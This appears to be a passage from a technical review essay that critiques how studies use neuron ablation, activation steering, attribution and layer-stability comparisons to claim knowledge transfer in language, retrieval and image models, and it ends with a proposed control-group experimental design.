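The researchers zeroed the 1,000 neurons that did most to move each language toward the shared region, about 0.2% of all neurons, and compared the effect with that of 1,000 random neurons from the same layers. They looked at factual questions that the model had originally answered with an F1 above 0.5, where F1 measures the overlap in words with the correct answer:

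| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, original F1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without transfer neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Aya expanse-8B, original F1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Change without transfer neurons | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Change without random neurons | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

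The paper concludes that these neurons are essential to reasoning. That overstates the LLaMA3 result. With the neurons removed, the model wrote gibberish and scored zero on a multiple-choice test, well below chance, so it had lost the ability to answer at all. The Aya result is better evidence because the model's writing stayed largely coherent while its scores on the same test fell by 8 to 10 points in Japanese, Korean and French. Removing random neurons made almost no difference.

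The comparison with random neurons doesn't control for how far each neuron moves the hidden state. The selection rule favours neurons that move it a long way, and random neurons typically move it much less. Neurons that move it as far as the selected ones, but in a different direction, might harm task performance just as much.

Late-layer neurons have a more recognisable role, which is to move the hidden state back toward a particular language. Without them, the models sometimes answered an Italian prompt sensibly in English, or a Japanese one in Chinese. Researchers found these examples by manually reviewing 50 texts per language, relying on machine translation for three of the four languages.

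### Scaling activations instead of replacing them

Those experiments test necessity. For gains, the main positive result comes from Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*. Their method, CLAS, multiplies activations instead of overwriting them, so that they still depend on the input. In a few late layers, it scales the neurons as follows:

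- shared neurons, active in two or more languages: new activation = (1 − λ) × old activation
- language-specific neurons: new activation = (1 + α) × old activation

Here λ is the number of language-specific neurons divided by the number of shared ones, which is small, and the researchers choose α for each task. English is left alone. These are the average changes in score, in points, compared with replacing activations by their averages as Mondal and colleagues did:

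| | Llama 3.1 8B, averages | Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS | Qwen 2.5 7B, averages | Qwen 2.5 7B, CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | −0.2 | +2.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Choosing a story's ending | −0.4 | +2.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases | −2.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harry Potter quiz | −3.8 | +1.0 | −4.1 | +1.8 |
| XQuAD | +0.1 | +5.3 | −11.0 | +1.2 |

CLAS improved every average, but Qwen's XQuAD score in Hindi fell by 7 points. The effect also depended on the layers. On the story task, Llama scored 83.4% unaltered, 85.6% with CLAS in the late layers, 75.4% with it in the middle layers and 72.6% with it in the early layers.

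For both models, the best value of α on the story task and XQuAD was −1, which multiplies the language-specific neurons by zero. The best version of CLAS on these tasks is therefore an ablation. If the gains come from removing those neurons, the models do these tasks better without them, which is the opposite of sufficiency. The gains could also come from the slight weakening of the shared neurons. Pokharel and colleagues report no test with random neurons in the same layers, which would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

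Some of the XQuAD gain probably comes from shorter answers. In both German examples in the paper, the unaltered Llama gave the right answer and then kept writing, while the version with CLAS stopped. F1 penalises the extra words, so a correct two-word answer followed by ten more words scores 0.29 instead of 1. Learning to stop is an improvement, but it doesn't give the model access to knowledge from another language.

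### Neurons, intervention or task

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because most of them test different claims. The transfer neurons and CRANE's Vietnamese neurons are necessary, whereas Mondal and colleagues looked for performance gains. A model can need a neuron without performing better when that neuron is more active.

The choice of neurons explains part of what remains. Mondal and colleagues' two selection rules picked largely different neurons, so there is no single agreed set of "language-specific" neurons. The early transfer neurons are mostly not language-specific. Dutch and Italian share most of theirs, and removing one language's neurons displaces the hidden states of other languages about as much as its own.

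The choice of intervention also matters. Pokharel and colleagues believe that CLAS does better than overwriting activations with averages because it preserves the variation in a neuron's activations. This can't fully explain the tasks on which α was −1, because that setting zeroes the activations, which removes their variation as completely as overwriting does. Inserting a large constant may do more harm than zeroing.

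Whether a changed neuron matters may depend most on the task. Mondal and colleagues found that zeroing language neurons made the models clearly worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected their performance on XNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels. The damage was greater on XQuAD, where the model has to produce the words of the answer. This fits the large prediction errors that Armstrong and colleagues found, and suggests that many language neurons help produce a language's words and contribute less to judging what a sentence means.

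Starting scores differ too. Llama scored 70% to 80% on XNLI after Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned it for the task, but 42% in the CLAS experiments, which used an instruction-tuned version without that training. Among the three languages in both studies, CLAS raised XNLI scores most in Urdu, from 36% to 44%. Guessing gives 33%, so the model had plenty of room to improve just by choosing labels more sensibly. Running both interventions on the same neurons in the same fine-tuned model would separate these explanations.

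### Counting neurons by attribution

Removing neurons one at a time is slow, so some researchers estimate each neuron's contribution and count the neurons that pass a threshold. Reichman and Heck did this in 2024 for dense retrievers, models that turn a question and a passage into lists of numbers and treat similar lists as a match. They compared BERT with DPR, a retriever fine-tuned from BERT, and concluded that fine-tuning spreads access to existing knowledge over more neurons without adding new knowledge.

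Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, repeated the analysis and extended it to other retrievers. To estimate a neuron's contribution, they scaled its weights w from zero to their trained values in 20 steps and averaged how strongly the output P responded to a small change in them:

attribution = ∫ ∂P(s × w)/∂w ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

A neuron counts as active on a text if its attribution is more than 10% of the highest attribution in the network (1% for the Llama models).

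The claim about spreading held for DPR's question encoder on two datasets. After fine-tuning, more hidden neurons passed the threshold, and in the early layers fewer of the units that receive their output did. DPR's passage encoder showed only the increase in hidden neurons. Fine-tuning reduced the number of active hidden neurons in Contriever, another retriever based on BERT, and in RepLlama, which is based on Llama.

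The evidence that fine-tuning adds no knowledge was also weaker for Llama than for BERT. Probes identified the relevant passage about as well from BERT's activations as from DPR's, but they did 18% to 22% better on RepLlama's deeper layers than on the original Llama's. In those layers, fine-tuning had at least made the information easier for probes to read.

A change in one neuron can alter the count of active neurons, because the threshold is a tenth of the highest attribution. Suppose four neurons have attributions of 1.0, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. The threshold is 0.1, so three of them count as active. If fine-tuning raises the first to 3.0, the threshold rises to 0.3 and only that neuron counts, even though the other three contribute as much as before. Yao and colleagues also doubt that attribution is reliable for dense retrieval. They measured each neuron's effect on the list of numbers for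 a single text, and a neuron can change that list without changing which passage the retriever ranks first. Ablating the counted neurons, separately ablating an equal number of random ones, and comparing the resulting rankings would test whether retrieval depends on the counted neurons.

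## Whether an unchanged neuron shows that knowledge was transferred

Ablation can show that a task depends on a neuron, but not which stage of training produced the neuron's response. Rethmeier and colleagues describe neuron 1360 in their LSTM, which responded strongly to "no" in both Wikipedia articles and film reviews, and to "but" in the reviews. The Hellinger distance between its two distributions was low. They conclude that the neuron transferred its knowledge, and suggest that its sensitivity to disagreement helps process sentiment.

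An unchanged neuron shows that knowledge was transferred only if the network would have lacked this response, or done worse, without the source training. Comparing the network's activations before and after training can't establish this, because behavioural transfer is measured against a second network that never had the source training.

### A frozen layer never changes

Freezing a layer keeps its weights constant, so if its inputs also stay the same, every measure of change in its activations is zero. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how useful frozen layers are. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves of about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer network on one half, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them,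 and trained the remaining layers on the other half.

The frozen layers did not change in any of these networks, but their accuracy varied. With one or two copied layers, the new network was about as accurate as one trained only on the target half (62.5%). With seven, accuracy fell by about 8%, or by about 25% when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones. When the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, three of them brought accuracy close to chance, although better settings might have helped.

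Layers that are free to change may also change little for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained image networks on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The first layer of ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, changed much less than the first layer of a network with 2 million. This happened even when ResNet-50 started from random weights and so had no earlier knowledge to preserve. The researchers think the layer changed little because ResNet-50 was much larger than the task required.

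The comparison suggests that a pretrained layer's stability is a better measure of transfer when it is compared with the stability of a randomly initialized layer after the same training. In the networks tested, only the lowest two pretrained layers or blocks were clearly more stable than their randomly initialized counterparts.

### A detector that the target task would have produced anyway

The first layer of an image network trained on photographs nearly always develops Gabor filters, which are neurons that respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle. Yosinski and colleagues point out that these filters appear with any dataset and almost any training objective. Suppose a network learns such a filter from one set of photographs and keeps it unchanged through fine-tuning on another. Removing the filter may well hurt performance, but a network trained only on the second set would probably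 have developed one too. Neurons that respond to a single common word may be the equivalent in language models.

The earlier training can still help by supplying the filter sooner. When Raghu and colleagues copied weights pretrained on ImageNet into only some layers of ResNet-50, the first layer alone gave the largest gain in training speed. They then filled that layer with Gabor filters computed from a formula, and the network did just as well, so the benefit did not depend on anything particular to ImageNet.

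Even a familiar detector, such as a Gabor filter, may not emerge on every task. One of the small networks did not seem to learn Gabor filters when trained from scratch on retinal photographs. When it was first pretrained on ImageNet, training on the photographs erased some of the Gabor filters it had already learned. The only way to find out what the target task produces by itself is to train a network on it from scratch and examine what it learns.

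### A preference that later layers no longer use

A neuron can also keep its response while the layers above it stop using it. If its activation on "not" is 0.8 at both checkpoints but its outgoing weight drops from 2 to 0, its contribution drops from 1.6 to 0, which a preference distribution would not show.

A control experiment by Yosinski and colleagues shows a milder version. They copied the lower layers of a trained network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the same images as before. The copied neurons were identical to the originals and suited the task because they had been trained on it. Yet accuracy fell when the copy ended at any layer from 3 to 6, with the largest drops at layers 4 and 5. The researchers suggest that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other while they trained together, and that the new upper layers could not relearn this arrangement on their own.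 When the copied layers were trained too, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

Ablation would identify a disconnected neuron, because removing it would change nothing, but it would not show whether training on the target task would have produced a Gabor filter anyway.

### Image networks with and without source training

These older studies also compared scores with and without the source data. In Yosinski's experiment, copying layers from a network trained on the other half of ImageNet and then fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy by an average of 1.6% over training on the target half alone. Some of that gain could have come from training for twice as long, but it was still 1.4% when compared with networks that had trained twice on the target half, so most of it depended on the images in the other half.

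Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining had much smaller effects on performance with medical images. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. On the full set of retinal photographs, ResNet-50 scored 96.7% with ImageNet weights and 96.4% without, and pretraining made almost no difference to the smaller networks.

They also tested whether pretrained weights help for reasons unrelated to what they detect. For each layer, they computed the mean and variance of the pretrained weights and drew new random weights with the same mean and variance. This destroys every detector and keeps only the scale. Training still sped up noticeably, and with little data the scores rose too:

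| Retinal photographs used | Random start | Scale only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 photographs, scale alone gave about three quarters of the benefit of pretraining. The differences in the other rows are too small to divide up reliably. A researcher who found stable neurons in the pretrained network and a gain of 1.5 points could easily have credited the neurons with the whole gain.

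Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, removed shared content from the target images by cutting each image into square blocks and shuffling them. The smallest blocks were single pixels, which preserve an image's colours but not its shapes. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretrained networks shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the networks were reusing shape detectors, but on quick line drawings it did not. Pretrained networks also kept learning at a fairly steady speed on shuffled images, while randomly initialised networks slowed down drastically. The researchers attribute these remaining benefits to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values. They did not repeat Raghu's test of scale here, so scale could account for part of the benefits.

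They also used CKA to compare ResNet-50 networks trained on chest X-rays:

| Networks compared | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights | 0.671 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned and its pretrained original | 0.623 | 0.045 |
| Fine-tuned and trained from scratch | 0.004 | 0.081 |
| Two trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The first layer kept its pretrained arrangement, while training from scratch produced a quite different one. This is better evidence of inheritance than stability alone, but it doesn't show that the inheritance was useful, since both fine-tuned networks and those trained from scratch reached high accuracy. In the last block, the fine-tuned network was closer to a network trained from scratch than to its pretrained version, so the X-ray task seems to have shaped that block more than ImageNet did. However, all the values for that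 block are low, and the difference could be noise.

### Language models with and without source training

The closest counterpart in language models is in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). Hu, Petty and colleagues trained a transformer with 160 million parameters for 500 steps on an artificial language of brackets, and then for 10,000 steps on English. In the bracket language, every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}".

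Training on brackets first lowered the model's error on English text and improved its judgements of grammar. It also let a larger model, with a billion parameters, reach the same final error with 33% fewer tokens in total. Starting with random strings made the model worse at English than no earlier training did, so the benefit doesn't come from just any earlier training. Strings that imitated the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples, but not the matching rule, helped less than the real bracket language. An extra 500 steps of English text also helped less than 500 steps of brackets.

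Hu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the benefit. They studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, rather than hidden neurons. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the English stage, they kept only those heads active and replaced the output of each of the others with its average. The model did better with these heads than with a random half or with the remaining half.

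This shows that heads the model used for brackets remained important for English. But the same heads might have become important without training on brackets, because their random starting weights may have suited them to the role. Running the test on a model trained only on English from the same starting weights would settle this, but Hu and colleagues did not report doing so.

Bracket training also improved the model's handling of word forms, such as plural endings, but keeping only the bracket heads damaged that ability much more than it damaged syntax. So source training can improve an ability that mostly depends on other parts of the network, and a search for preserved units would not detect that improvement.

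Cross-lingual studies compare scores more often than they run ablations. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Pre-trained wav2vec2-based Models*, a typical study from 2025, fine-tuned speech models that had each been pretrained on one language, along with a model that had no pretraining. The model without pretraining came last in all 18 target languages, which shows that earlier speech training helped, though training on any language might have given that benefit. The order of the other models is more informative. For Portuguese, Spanish pretraining worked best, followed by Italian, French, Dutch and Swedish. The advantage of Spanish over Swedish can't be a general benefit of speech training, although it could come from differences in the recordings.

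The comparison also has to control for the amount and type of training data. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), which studies tasks about word meaning, points out that a multilingual model may beat a single-language one because it was fine-tuned on about ten times as much data, or because that data included the target language. Its experiments hold the amount of data constant and separate models trained on the target language from those that were not.

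Scores from finished models have a related weakness. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that the usual measures confuse better transfer with better accuracy in the source language. They propose an adjusted score and apply it to 20 models. Their results suggest that transfer has clearly improved over time but has grown more slowly with model size than expected. An adjusted score makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't replace a comparison with a model that lacked the source training.

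Longpre and colleagues do have such models, and they found that pairs of languages with the same script had an average transfer score of −0.23, against −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. A shared script reduced the interference, but the average was still negative. Other studies have found that languages with a common script tend to share neurons, so a model could have many shared neurons for two languages and still learn each of them more slowly than it would have alone.

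Whether transfer helps or hurts can also depend on when training stops. Longpre and colleagues trained 130 single-language models from a multilingual checkpoint and compared that with starting from scratch. The more efficient starting point depended on the amount of computation, so the same inherited neurons could count as helpful after a certain amount of training and harmful after a different amount.

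### Change without learning in the rat brain

A change in a neuron's activations may not show learning, either. Rethmeier and colleagues cite a rat study by Singh and colleagues as similar to their own work. Its main result was that brain activity changed between two periods of sleep whether or not the rat had learned in between. The change was about as large in the 17 sessions in which a rat stuck to one strategy as in the ten in which it learned a rule. Humphries repeated the finding in a 2024 talk on the same brain region.

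The rat study is less comparable to TX-Ray than the citation implies, because it did not measure what each neuron preferred. But Singh and colleagues also tested what caused the change. They shuffled the gaps between each neuron's spikes, which preserves how readily it fires but destroys its coordination with the others. The shuffled recordings changed between the two sleep periods almost exactly as much as the real ones, so changes in the excitability of individual neurons were enough to produce the change. In an artificial network, a larger bias on one neuron could change many preference distributions without the network learning anything about the words in them.

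What set the learning sessions apart was the direction of the change. For each session, the researchers computed

C = (D₁ − D₂) / (D₁ + D₂),

where D₁ is the distance from activity in the maze to the sleep before it, and D₂ the distance to the sleep after it. In one learning session these were 0.34 and 0.26, which gives 0.13. A positive value means that the later sleep resembled the maze activity more than the earlier sleep did. At fine time scales, C was consistently positive when the rat had learned and had no consistent sign when it had not. The experimenters did not decide which sessions would involve learning, so this is a correlation. It is still much more specific than the size of the change.

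### A design that could support a claim of transfer

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a classifier of Portuguese film reviews uses knowledge of negation that it gained from English ones. The researcher trains four groups of networks on the same Portuguese reviews, and varies what comes before:

- **English reviews.** This is the group that the claim is about.
- **Nothing.** If these networks develop equally useful negation neurons, Portuguese training is enough to explain them.
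- **More Portuguese reviews**, for as many steps as the English stage. This rules out longer training as the cause, as Yosinski's control did.
- **Unrelated text**, such as English recipes, in the same amount. This rules out benefits that any text would bring, including better-scaled weights. English reviews with the words of each sentence shuffled would be a stricter control, because they keep the vocabulary and remove most of the information about what "not" applies to.

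Each group needs several networks with different random starts. In Raghu's chest X-ray results, the score for one condition was 88.3% without pretraining and 88.9% with it, but repeated runs varied by more than a point. Those runs also shared a single set of pretrained weights, so they didn't capture variation between pretraining runs. To capture that variation here, the English stage needs to be repeated too.

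To measure change, the researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and computes the repeat-measurement baseline for each neuron. Neurons with the same number in separately trained networks don't generally correspond, so the researcher has to use the same rule to select neurons in every network. For example, the rule could select the 50 neurons whose activations best separate sentences with a negation from matched sentences without one. This rule returns 50 neurons even if none of them separate the sentences well, so the researcher should also report how well they do.

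Finally, the researcher ablates the selected neurons in every group, and the same number of random neurons for comparison. Here are invented results, averaged over the networks in each group. The last two columns give two possible outcomes of the ablation, in points of accuracy lost beyond the loss from removing random neurons:

| Training before the Portuguese reviews | Accuracy (%) | Loss, outcome A | Loss, outcome B |
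|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 84 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 78 | 1 | 5 |
| More Portuguese reviews | 79 | 1 | 5 |
| English recipes | 80 | 1 | 5 |

Behavioural transfer, measured by accuracy, is 6 points, or 4 after comparison with the recipes. In outcome A, the negation neurons matter much more in networks that trained on English reviews, which supports the claim. In outcome B, they matter just as much in networks that did not train on English reviews, so English training still helped, but these neurons don't account for the improvement. A researcher who trained only the first group would see a loss of 5 points in either outcome, perhaps from neurons that had not changed since the English stage.

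Even outcome A doesn't mean that the neurons account for 5 points of the gain. A network that inherits good negation neurons may never develop an alternative, so it may depend on them more than a network that had to find its own solution. A more direct test of whether these neurons are enough to produce the benefit would be to copy only their weights into a fresh network before Portuguese training, much as Raghu and colleagues copied single layers.

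Parts of this design are already in use. Saxena had translation networks with and without earlier stages, but only one run of each. Hu and colleagues' work mainly lacks ablation in models trained without the source stage. Training a large language model from scratch several times is too expensive for most researchers, but all four groups can start from the same pretrained checkpoint. Their neurons then begin with the same numbering, but the experiment tests only what the English reviews added. If the checkpoint already handles negation in Portuguese, all four groups will inherit that ability, and the comparison will not show where it came from.
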